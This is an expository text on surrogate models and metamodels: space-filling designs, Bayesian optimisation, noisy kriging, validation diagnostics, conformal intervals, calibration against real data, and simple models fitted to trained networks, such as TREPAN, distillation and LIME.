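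McKay and colleagues tested Latin hypercube sampling on a reactor-safety program that simulates a water pipe losing pressure after a rupture. They estimated the average pressure over the possible values of four uncertain inputs, using samples of 16 runs and repeating the procedure 50 times. The estimates from Latin hypercubes had about a quarter of the standard deviation of those from purely random samples, so random sampling would need about 16 times as many runs to match them. They also proved that a Latin hypercube estimates the average at least as precisely as random sampling if the output only rises or only falls as each input increases. These results concern averages, and they did not fit a kriging metamodel.

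A Latin hypercube can still be a bad plan by chance. The random matching might pair the lowest values of both inputs, then the next lowest, and so on, which would put all the runs on a diagonal line and leave most of the square empty. Barton advises generating many Latin hypercubes and keeping a good one, for instance the one whose two closest runs are farthest apart. According to *Exploratory Designs*, maximising that distance without the Latin hypercube rule often puts the runs in the corners of the region when there are many inputs, so that each input takes only two values.

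### Choosing the next run

After a first batch of runs, modellers can use the metamodel to help decide where the next run would be most useful, so they don't have to choose all the runs in advance.

If the goal is accuracy over the whole region, the obvious place for a new run is where the predictions are least certain. The variance formula alone is a poor guide to this because, for a given correlation, it depends on where the runs are, and their outputs affect only the overall scale σ². Van Beers describes a method for random simulators that makes more use of the outputs. The analyst runs the simulator several times at each of a few inputs, draws new samples from the results, refits the metamodel to each sample, and measures how much the predictions vary at some candidate inputs. The next run goes to the candidate where they vary most. On a single-server queue with ten settings in total,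 this method put more runs where the server was busy than a Latin hypercube did, and had a smaller average squared error on 32 test settings.

If the goal is to find the best input, accuracy in bad regions is a waste of effort. Jones and colleagues choose each run by its expected improvement, an idea that SMT's *Efficient Global Optimization (EGO)*, the documentation of a software toolbox, traces to earlier work by Mockus and colleagues in the Soviet Union. Suppose lower outputs are better, and call the lowest output so far *f*min. A new run improves on it by *f*min minus the new output, or by zero if the new output is higher. Under the Gaussian process, the average improvement at *x* is

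$$EI(x) = (f_{\min} - \hat{y})\,\Phi(z) + u\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f_{\min} - \hat{y}}{u}$$

where *u* is the standard deviation of the prediction, φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the area under that curve to the left of *z*. The first term rewards a good prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

The queue can illustrate this if fast service costs money. Say the manager wants to minimise the average wait plus 50(1 − *s*). The two earlier runs then have total costs of 13.2 at *s* = 0.8 and 13.1 at *s* = 0.9, so *f*min is 13.1. There are three candidates for the next run:

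| Mean service time | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Exact cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14.68 | 1.52 | 0.12 | 14.75 |
| 0.85 | 13.15 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 12.32 |
| 0.95 | 11.62 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 20.55 |

For the candidate at 0.95, *z* = (13.1 − 11.62)/1.52 = 0.97, and the expected improvement is 1.48 × 0.83 + 1.52 × 0.25, or about 1.6. The one at 0.85 has a positive expected improvement even though its predicted cost is slightly above the best so far, because the prediction might be too high.

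The method picks 0.95 for the third run, which gives a cost of 20.55, by far the worst yet, but corrects the metamodel. With the same correlation, and the mean and σ² re-estimated from all three runs, the expected improvement is 3.3 at 0.85 and below 0.1 at 0.75. The fourth run is therefore made at 0.85 and gives a cost of 12.32, close to the true minimum of 12.28 at 0.86. A search like this can recover from a bad correlation because it checks each prediction with a run, as the etching experimenters did when they followed their plane uphill.

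The analyst can also use expected improvement to decide when to stop, which is when no candidate's expected improvement is large enough to justify another run. If the metamodel's stated uncertainty is too small, the analyst may stop too early. Statisticians call this kind of search Bayesian optimisation. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) traces its use in engineering design to the 1960s and says it had recently become very popular for tuning hyperparameters, the settings that machine-learning developers choose before training.

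### Noisy simulators

A real queue simulation gives a different average wait each time, so a metamodel that passes exactly through every result would copy the noise. Stochastic kriging, which Barton credits to Ankenman, Nelson and Staum, adds a noise term. The analyst runs each input several times and takes the average, *ȳ*. In the simplest version, the variance of each average goes on the diagonal of a table Σ, and the prediction becomes

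$$\hat{y}(x) = m + k'\left(K + \Sigma/\sigma^2\right)^{-1}(\bar{y} - m)$$

The prediction at a run no longer has to equal the observed average. In the two-run example, suppose that the average has a variance of 0.2 at *s* = 0.8 and 4 at *s* = 0.9, where waits vary more. The prediction at 0.8 rises only from 3.2 to 3.3, but the prediction at 0.9 drops from 8.1 to 7.0, because the metamodel gives less weight to the noisy result and more to the neighbouring run and the mean.

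This is usually sensible, but it works badly for a queue, because the wait is noisiest where it rises most steeply. Barton fitted Gaussian processes to the same 18 runs as his polynomials. When he let the noise vary between settings, the curve predicted badly at high service times because it stayed close to the lower waits nearby. When he assumed equal noise everywhere, the curve was more accurate at high service times but wobbled, although the true wait always rises with service time. He points out that such a wobble is hard to notice when there are too many inputs to plot the whole surface.

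A Gaussian process can still do better than a polynomial on a noisy simulator. Van Beers describes a test on an inventory model with two inputs, the stock level at which a shop reorders and the level it orders up to. A textbook example used a second-order polynomial fitted to 36 evenly spread settings with five runs each. Van Beers and Kleijnen chose 36 settings one after another, also with five runs each, and fitted a kriging metamodel. Its errors on 420 test settings were substantially smaller than the polynomial's. The settings and the type of metamodel both differed, so the test can't separate their contributions.

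### Too many runs, too many inputs

*Historical Perspective* remarks that a metamodel is useless if it takes more work than the simulator, and a Gaussian process fitted to many runs can take more. With *n* runs, *K* has *n*² entries, and the work of inverting it grows with *n*³, so doubling the number of runs makes the inversion take eight times as long. For 1,000 runs this is trivial on a modern computer. For 100,000 runs *K* has ten billion entries, which take up about 80 gigabytes, and inverting it takes a million times as much work as for 1,000. Maximum likelihood multiplies the work again, because every trial value of θ needs a new *K*.

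One approximation reduces the work by setting the correlation to exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so that most entries of *K* are zero. Another builds the function from a limited number of fixed shapes. In 2008 Cressie and Johannesson used 396 such shapes to map 173,000 satellite measurements of ozone, and the largest matrix they had to invert was 396 by 396. Both approximations lose some detail in the correlation between runs.

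As the number of inputs grows, new points tend to lie farther from the existing runs, and faster computers don't solve this problem. Suppose every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For two randomly chosen points, the squared difference in each input averages 1/6, and these add up over the inputs. If points a distance *d* apart have a correlation of exp(−(*d*/0.5)²/2), two points at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.5 with two inputs but only 0.001 with twenty. With twenty inputs, most new points are therefore far from every run, and the metamodel predicts little more than the mean.

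It helps if only a few inputs matter. An input with a θ near zero adds little to the distance between runs, so the runs stay close together in the inputs that matter. Simpson and colleagues cite two problems with 20 inputs in which 30 to 50 runs were enough for a useful approximation. The researchers thought their method could handle 30 to 40 inputs if only a few of them mattered.

Kriging isn't always worth the extra effort, even with few inputs. Simpson and colleagues describe a design study of a supersonic airliner in which kriging and polynomial metamodels gave similar results with both five and ten inputs, because the outputs were close to quadratic. For a rocket nozzle with three inputs, neither was consistently better.

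### Neural networks as metamodels

In 1997, Simpson and colleagues recommended polynomials for problems with fewer than ten inputs, kriging for highly nonlinear problems with fewer than about 50, and neural networks for anything larger. They warned that a network often needed more than 10,000 training examples and was only worth building for repeated use. Two statisticians they quoted said the usual procedure included running a workstation for two or three weeks.

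Neural networks scale better than Gaussian processes to large numbers of runs, because training adjusts the weights on a few examples at a time instead of inverting a table of all the runs. Going through twice as many runs takes about twice as long. A network can also produce many related outputs at once, whereas modellers usually fit a separate Gaussian process to each. For these reasons, neural networks have become the main choice for simulators whose output is a whole field or a moving shape. One example is the crash network from the first section, which was roughly 350 times as fast as the ordinary simulator on a reduced model.

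Gaussian processes are still used where runs are scarce and the output is a few numbers, as in the 2025 skin-tension metamodel mentioned earlier. They also provide a variance, which expected improvement requires and an ordinary neural network lacks. A common substitute is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Far from the training runs, however, the networks may all give the same wrong answer, a weakness similar to that of an assumed correlation.

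## Checking a metamodel and matching a simulator to the real world

*A methodology for fitting and validating metamodels in simulation* distinguishes between comparing a metamodel with the simulator and comparing it with the real system. A metamodel that matches the simulator closely can still predict the real system badly. A poor match can also predict the real system well if its errors happen to cancel the simulator's. Suppose a flood simulator predicts that a river will rise to 4 metres, and the river actually reaches 5. A metamodel that predicts 4.9 is close to the true level despite being a poor copy of the simulator, but its error may not cancel the simulator's in the next flood.

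The comparison with the simulator is easier, because the analyst can usually run the simulator again but can't order another flood.

### Runs that played no part in the fitting

A metamodel's errors on the runs used to fit it are a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs, and for a Gaussian process without a noise term they are always zero. The usual test is to run the simulator on new inputs and compare its outputs with the metamodel's predictions. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, advise choosing test inputs that cover the whole region where people will use the metamodel, because it may be inaccurate in any part left untested.

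If extra runs take too long, the analyst can use leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one run, refits the metamodel to the others, predicts the missing output, and repeats this for every run. For example, we can fit a quadratic to the exact waits of the single-server queue at the six service times from 0.70 to 0.95. At 0.95, the curve misses the true wait of 18.05 by only 1.1. If we remove that run and refit, the curve predicts 11.65, an error of 6.4. The original error was small because the run at 0.95 strongly influenced the fit. At 0.80, where the run has less influence, the error grows only from 1.0 to 1.5.

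Leave-one-out can't detect problems in a region without any runs, because every test point comes from the original design. It is still a way to choose between metamodels with little computation. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, recommend comparing several types on each problem, since their performance varies so much with the data. The chosen metamodel's score tends to be slightly optimistic, so new simulator runs are a better final test.

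### Testing the stated uncertainty

New runs can also test the uncertainty that a Gaussian process states. For each run, divide the error by the standard deviation that the metamodel gave for that input. If the metamodel is right about its own uncertainty, about 95% of these standardised errors lie between −2 and 2. Bastos and O'Hagan explain what different patterns of error suggest:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
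|---|---|
| Large errors of the same sign in one region | The metamodel's mean has the wrong shape there |
| Large errors close to the fitted runs | The assumed correlation extends too far |
| Large errors with no pattern | The overall variance σ² is too low |
| Errors more spread out in one region than another | The output changes faster in some places than in others |

They warn that these causes interact, so the table is only a guide.

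Looking at errors one at a time can miss a problem, because predictions at neighbouring inputs should be wrong in similar ways. Put the raw errors in a column *e*, and the variances and covariances that the metamodel gives for them in a table *V*. The Mahalanobis distance combines them into one number:

$$M = e'V^{-1}e$$

If the metamodel is valid, *M* should be close to the number of test runs. Suppose two test runs have standardised errors of +1 and −1. Neither error is unusual on its own, but if their correlation under the metamodel is 0.9, errors of this size should nearly always have the same sign. *M* is therefore 20, well above the expected value of about 2. Two errors of +1 would give an *M* of about 1.05.

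Bastos and O'Hagan show the difference on a formula with two inputs, which they treat as a simulator. They fitted a Gaussian process to 20 runs and tested it on 25 more. The squares of the standardised errors added up to 24.4, almost exactly the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell within their 95% intervals. But *M* was 70, against an expected 25 with a standard deviation of 12. The worst conflicts were at low values of the first input. When the second input is close to zero, the formula's output climbs from 3 to almost 14 as the first input goes from 0 to about 0.2, then slowly declines to about 10. The 20 runs had not covered the steep part well, and the fitted correlation was too smooth for it. When they refitted the process with 50 runs and tested it on 30 new ones, *M* was 51, still too high but much closer to its expected value.

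A metamodel built from very many runs can fail such a test because its stated uncertainty is so small that even tiny errors look significant. Bastos and O'Hagan think it may still be good enough, depending on its use.

### A metamodel of light reflected by plants

Bastos and O'Hagan's second example is the Nilson–Kuusk model, a scientific simulator that calculates how much light a uniform canopy of plants reflects. It has five inputs: the angle of the sun, the leaf area above each unit of ground, the relative size of the leaves, how much they clump together, and a parameter called λ. They used 150 runs for fitting and 100 for testing, each set from its own Latin hypercube.

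The metamodel failed badly. Only 80 of the 100 test outputs fell within their 95% intervals, and *M* was 750 instead of about 100. The errors showed no pattern when plotted against each of the first four inputs, but they were much more spread out when λ was above 700. The simulator's output also shifted there. λ is presumably the wavelength in nanometres, because leaves reflect far more near-infrared light, just beyond 700, than red light. As with the queue, a single correlation for the whole range can't represent such a change.

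The natural remedy would have been more runs with λ near 700, but Bastos and O'Hagan didn't have the simulator's code. Instead, they moved 50 randomly chosen test runs into the fitting set, replaced the straight-line trend in λ with a fourth-order polynomial, and predicted the logarithm of the output. On the other 50 test runs, 94% of the outputs fell within their intervals and *M* was 64, within the normal range for 50 runs. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but it is imperfect because those 50 runs had already helped to reveal the problem.

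The original failure happened inside the fitted range, so staying within that range would not have prevented it. The repaired metamodel could easily be worse outside the range, and none of the tests covers that region. Far from the runs, its predictions depend mainly on its mean, which now includes a fourth power of λ, and it predicts the logarithm of the output.

### Intervals for any metamodel

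Conformal prediction can put intervals around the predictions of any metamodel, including a neural network, without assuming a particular distribution for its errors. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the simplest version:

1. Run the simulator on *n* new inputs, called the calibration set, and record the size of the metamodel's error on each.
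2. Choose the share *C* of future outputs that the intervals should contain.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)*C*, rounded up.
4. Add this error to every new prediction to get the top of its interval, and subtract it to get the bottom.

With 100 calibration runs and a target of 90%, this is the 91st smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a prediction of 5 gets an interval from 4.2 to 5.8. An analyst who already has a rough uncertainty estimate for each input can correct it in the same way. In step 1, the analyst then records how much each error exceeds its estimate, and in step 4 uses the estimate plus the correction.

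The share of future outputs that the intervals contain is their coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees that

$$C \le \text{average coverage} \le C + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 100 calibration runs, coverage averages between 90% and 91% over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. But an analyst normally has only one set, and coverage varies from set to set. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that with 100 runs, nearly half of all calibration sets give intervals with less than 90% coverage, and about a tenth give less than 86%. With 1,000 runs, the typical deviation from the average shrinks from about three percentage points to one.

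They propose a different guarantee, in which the analyst chooses a minimum coverage and how confident to be of reaching it. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage with 100 runs, the analyst uses the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This makes the intervals wider, sometimes too wide to be useful. In that case, the analyst can accept a lower minimum coverage or less confidence.

Both guarantees require the calibration inputs and the future inputs to come from the same distribution. Runs that an optimiser chose because they looked promising can't serve as a calibration set for the whole region. Neither guarantee covers out-of-distribution inputs, such as a service time of 0.5 in a queue metamodel calibrated on service times between 0.70 and 0.95.

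Even on the right distribution, intervals with 90% coverage overall can nearly always miss the true value in one region. In the queue, they might contain the true wait at every setting except the busiest tenth, where a manager most needs them. Calibrating separately in each region can help, but it splits the runs into smaller sets, so the coverage in each region varies more. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues designed their guarantee partly for this situation.

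### Fitting a simulator to real observations

All these methods compare a metamodel only with its simulator. In *Learning model discrepancy*, Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020) point out that every simulator differs from reality to some extent, even with the true values of its parameters. Many of those values are unknown. In a climate model, for example, one parameter may control how fast the deep ocean takes up heat. Calibration means estimating such parameters from real observations. Traditionally, modellers adjusted them until the simulator fitted the data, then made predictions as if the fitted values were certain.

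Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that keeps track of the remaining uncertainty and also tries to correct the simulator's own errors. They write each observation as

$$y_{\text{real}}(x) = \rho\, f(x, t) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* stands for the conditions that people can set or measure, *t* for the unknown parameters, and *f* for the simulator. The scale factor ρ is also unknown, though later versions often leave it out. The discrepancy δ(*x*) is the systematic gap between the scaled simulator output and reality, and ε is measurement noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried the method on data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk, Russia.

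They represent both the simulator and the discrepancy with Gaussian processes. The Gaussian process for the simulator is an ordinary metamodel, needed because calibration may try many thousands of parameter values. The calculation gives a probability distribution for *t* and a correction for the simulator's predictions. Collins and colleagues report that many analysts now fit the metamodel to the simulator first and leave it fixed during calibration. This saves computation and stops real observations from distorting the metamodel's approximation of the simulator.

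### Good fits with wrong parameters

The discrepancy creates a problem of its own. For any value of the parameters, some discrepancy makes the equation fit perfectly, namely whatever is left after subtracting the simulator's output from reality. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides, illustrates calibration with a simple machine. Its simulator multiplies the effort put in by a fixed efficiency. Suppose that the true efficiency is 0.6, but friction, which the simulator leaves out, takes away a sixth of the output. With no noise and ρ = 1, two of the possible fits are:

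| Effort | Real output | Discrepancy if efficiency is 0.5 | Discrepancy if efficiency is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 | −3 |

Both reproduce the data exactly, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't help the analyst choose between them. If the analyst leaves out the discrepancy, the only perfect fit is an efficiency of 0.5, and every new observation increases confidence in that wrong value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, found that ignoring the discrepancy produces biased and overconfident estimates.

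The problem hardly matters for predictions between the observations, because both fits give the same answer. Collins and colleagues say that many researchers still consider Kennedy and O'Hagan's method the best for this purpose. The problem matters when someone wants to know the efficiency itself or to predict far outside the data. At an effort of 60, a discrepancy modelled as a Gaussian process with mean zero may be close to zero. The fit with an efficiency of 0.5 then predicts 30, and the one with 0.6 predicts 36. If friction still reduces output by a sixth, the real output is 30, so the fit with the correct efficiency of 0.6 makes the worse prediction. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan emphasize that reliable extrapolation requires knowing about the discrepancy as well as the parameters.

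*Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which the researchers knew the true discrepancy. When they gave it to the calibration program, the program recovered the parameters stably. This suggests that most of the difficulty came from not knowing the discrepancy rather than from a bug in the program.

Later researchers have mostly responded by restricting the discrepancy or by redefining the goal:

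- **Prior knowledge.** The analyst can require the discrepancy to be small, smooth or of a known sign. Friction can only reduce the machine's output, which rules out every efficiency below 0.5 but can't choose between 0.5 and 0.6.
- **A new definition of the best parameters.** Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, describe a method by Tuo and Wu that looks for the parameters that minimise the total squared gap between simulator and reality. This normally has a single answer, but for the machine the answer is 0.5, which is not the physical efficiency.
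- **An orthogonal discrepancy.** Plumlee's version doesn't let the discrepancy imitate the effect of changing a parameter. A change in efficiency alters the machine's output in proportion to the effort, so the discrepancy can't contain any such trend. This also gives 0.5.
- **A known average discrepancy.** Li and colleagues, in earlier work, fix the average discrepancy at the true parameters over chosen regions. If engineers know from other measurements that friction takes away 2 units on average at these three efforts, the only possible efficiency is 0.6. Without such knowledge the default average is zero, and the answer is 0.5 again.
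- **Several outputs.** *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) explains that fitting several outputs at once can help, because the same parameters have to be consistent with all of them.

Only outside information recovers the true efficiency in this example. A method that always gives one answer can still give the wrong one.

Li and Xiong extend the approach with a known average discrepancy to cases where the effect of a wrong parameter isn't linear. They applied it to the multilayer mirrors used to make computer chips by extreme ultraviolet lithography. Their calibrated model accurately predicted how the mirrors respond to temperatures far above those in the fitted data, and did much better than existing calibration methods. The result is encouraging for extrapolation, but it comes from one application, and the method still relies on an assumption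 about the average discrepancy.

Analysts can also train the metamodel itself on real data. In *Bayesian Surrogate Training on Multiple Data Sources*, Reiser, Bürkner and Guthke (2024) either fit separate metamodels to simulations and measurements and combine their predictions, or fit one metamodel to both. In each case, the analyst chooses how much weight to give each source. The analyst may accept a worse match to the simulator to get a better match to the world, so the resulting metamodel needs separate tests against each.

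### Ruling out parameters by history matching

Instead of looking for the best parameters, an analyst can eliminate those that clearly don't fit. This is called history matching. For each setting *t* of the parameters, the analyst calculates an implausibility:

$$I(t) = \frac{|\text{observation} - \text{metamodel prediction at } t|}{\sqrt{v_{\text{metamodel}} + v_{\text{discrepancy}} + v_{\text{measurement}}}}$$

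The three variances describe how far the metamodel may be from the simulator, the simulator from reality, and the measurement from the true value. The usual rule is to discard settings with an implausibility above 3. For any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean, so the rule doesn't depend on a bell curve.

Suppose the observation is 10 and the metamodel predicts 14 at some setting. The variances are 1 for the metamodel, 0.5 for the discrepancy and 0.75 for the measurement. They add up to 2.25, whose square root is 1.5, so the implausibility is 4/1.5 = 2.67 and the analyst keeps the setting. The analyst then runs the simulator more times near this setting and refits the metamodel. If the refitted metamodel still predicts 14 but its variance falls to 0.19, the total variance is 1.44, the implausibility rises to 4/1.2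 = 3.33, and the analyst can rule the setting out.

In practice the analyst tests many settings this way, runs the simulator again only at some of those that remain, refits the metamodel there and repeats. Each round concentrates the slow simulator runs in a smaller region, where the metamodel can become more accurate. A setting that remains isn't necessarily a good one, because the metamodel may be too uncertain about it to rule it out.

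More runs don't reduce the variance of the discrepancy, and the analyst has to judge how large that variance is. If it were 1.5 instead of 0.5 in the example, the final implausibility would be 2.56 and the setting would not be ruled out. The *Discussion* in the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package calls this judgement difficult and subtle. It treats the discrepancy as a simple stand-in, with no true value of its own, for a very complicated difference.

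Sometimes history matching rules out every setting, which means the simulator can't reproduce the observation within the stated uncertainties. Either the simulator is worse than the analyst assumed, or one of the other variances is too small. Calibration would still return a best fit in this case.

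## Simple models fitted to the outputs of trained machine-learning models

A trained neural network often runs in a fraction of a second, so a metamodel of it usually saves less time than a metamodel of a crash simulator. People fit one mainly because the original model is too big for the device it should run on, too complex for people to understand, or both.

Fast runs also make the fitting easier, because the modeller can run the original model on thousands of inputs, including invented ones, instead of a few dozen. The original model learned from examples with known answers, so the modeller can measure the metamodel's accuracy, or how often it gives the right answer, as well as its fidelity.

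### Growing a decision tree from a network's answers

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests that ends in a class, such as "healthy" or "ill". Ordinary tree-growing programs divide the training examples at every test, so few examples remain for choosing the tests near the bottom. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got around this with TREPAN, a program that invents more examples and runs a trained network to label them. It works as follows:

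1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Find the leaf (an end point of the tree) where a new test could raise fidelity most. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 10% of inputs and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, ahead of one with 40% of inputs and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.
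3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, invent more by drawing each feature at random from its values in the training data, within the limits set by the tests above. Label them with the network.
4. Add the test that best separates the classes. It may have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Repeat until nearly every leaf contains a single class or the tree has 15 tests.

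Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the original labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

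TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters could be due to chance. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees contained 10 tests on average and C4.5's contained 155. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), later researchers still queried the network but changed the details, for instance by removing unimportant inputs first or using a different tree-growing program.

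### Fidelity without accuracy, and the reverse

A metamodel can match a network closely and still be inaccurate. If the network is right on 60% of inputs and the metamodel agrees with it on 99%, the metamodel is right on at most 61%. Two accurate models can also disagree often. If each is right on 90% of inputs in a two-class task, but they never make a mistake on the same input, they agree on only 80%.

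Craven and Shavlik's percentages show how many mistakes each tree copied. With two classes, tree and network are both right, both wrong, or split. Adding the two accuracies and the fidelity counts the cases where both are right three times and every other case once, so

$$\text{both right} = \frac{\text{network accuracy} + \text{tree accuracy} + \text{fidelity} - 100\%}{2}$$

For heart disease, the tree and the network were both right on 80.2% of cases. They agreed on 94.1%, so they were both wrong on 13.9%. The network was wrong on 15.5%, so the tree repeated about nine tenths of its mistakes. For promoters, the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes, and it was right more often than it agreed with the network.

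The network's mistakes are part of its behaviour, so a simple model that copies them is useful for studying the network, though the copied mistakes are a drawback if the simple model is meant to replace it.

### Compressing a large model into a small one

Bucila and colleagues introduced model compression in 2006 to make models smaller rather than easier to interpret. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes the method as running a large model, often an ensemble that averages its members' predictions, on plenty of unlabelled data and training a small network on its outputs. In the 2006 work, the small networks had a thousandth as many parameters as the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

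Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation. Researchers usually call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, which contains information about similarities between classes that a label lacks. In the paper's example, a good classifier shown a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than "carrot".

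These small probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them. A classifier first computes a score *zᵢ* for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. Suppose the scores are 30 for BMW, 20 for garbage truck and 10 for carrot:

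| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The student trains on the softened probabilities at the same high temperature and goes back to a temperature of 1 for use.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained on the labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It gave the answer 3 far too rarely until they raised one constant in its score for that digit, after which it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the constant using the test images, so the figure is somewhat too optimistic. The smaller network could have learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities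 that the large one gave to 3 on images of other digits.

Ba and Caruana found a similar benefit in speech recognition. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on labels, and one of about the same size had 21.6% when trained on an ensemble's scores. So a network of that size can represent a better function than training on labels finds. The ensemble's scores may help by smoothing over wrong labels and other irregularities that are hard to learn.

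A student model trained to imitate a teacher can perform well without matching it closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never agreed perfectly with their teachers, although those that agreed more also gained more from distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests distillation on models that identify which particle produced a jet, a spray of debris in a collider. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested and more than halved the gap on average. The students picked up some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

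Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers pay too little attention to the remaining differences between student and teacher. A student can match its teacher's score on the main test but give less reliable confidence estimates or handle unusual inputs less well. Wang cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores. That figure is the worst case from one kind of model, but it is a good reason to test a student on whatever its users will rely on.

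### LIME and the neighbourhood of one input

A readable model of an entire network may be too crude to be useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore fit a simple model around one input at a time, with a method called LIME. To explain how a classifier handled an email, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a linear formula that predicts its output from the words that remain. Versions closer to the original email count more. For an input *x*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

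$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *z* is one of the altered inputs, *d* is its distance from *x*, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω keeps the formula short, for instance by allowing at most ten words.

A small example shows why the neighbourhood matters. Suppose a model predicts a crop's yield from irrigation *w* and rainfall *r* as

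$$f(w, r) = 30 + w(4 - r)$$

We want to explain the model's predictions for a dry field (*w* = 3, *r* = 1) and a wet one (*w* = 3, *r* = 7). For each field, we run the model at four surrounding points, with each input one unit higher or lower. All four are equally far from the original point, so we give them equal weight.

| Field | *w* − 1, *r* − 1 | *w* − 1, *r* + 1 | *w* + 1, *r* − 1 | *w* + 1, *r* + 1 |
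|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 38 | 34 | 46 | 38 |
| Wet | 26 | 22 | 22 | 14 |

In the dry field, the yield averages 42 with more irrigation and 36 with less, so the coefficient of *w* is half the difference, or +3. In the wet field the averages are 18 and 24, and the coefficient is −3. The fitted formulas are

$$g_{\text{dry}} = 33 + 3w - 3r \qquad g_{\text{wet}} = 51 - 3w - 3r$$

Both formulas are off by only 1 at each of their four points. Irrigation helps in the dry formula and harms in the wet one, and each is correct for its own field. A farmer who applied the dry formula to the wet field would expect one more unit of water to raise the yield from 21 to 24, but the model predicts a fall to 18. A single linear formula fitted evenly to rainfall from 0 to 8 would show irrigation having no effect.

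Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each one used. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students; 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

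Later studies have been less favourable. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME because its neighbourhood width is hard to choose, its sampling ignores how features depend on each other, and its results vary from run to run. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured some of these problems.

For a network with two inputs, Burger fitted local models at 50 points near the network's decision boundary. The models' average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the points they were supposed to explain. Only 4% of the test samples were that close, so the overall error mostly reflected inputs farther away.

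Burger also explained 250 predictions of a model trained on census records, first with samples of similar real records and then with LIME's own sampling. The most important feature changed in 90% of the explanations, and the squared error on nearby real records rose from 0.006 to 0.017. The two procedures differ in several ways, so Burger doesn't attribute the changes to a single cause. In a more controlled comparison, Burger shuffled each feature separately among the similar records. This changed the most important feature in 20% of cases and left the error almost the same. Just drawing a new sample of similar records changed the most important feature in 8%.

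Sampling features independently can also produce unrealistic inputs. In breast-cancer data, a tumour's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66% of the samples fell where real cases are rare, compared with 12% when the sampling kept the correlation. TREPAN also generates its examples one feature at a time, so it may use many queries on cases that never occur.

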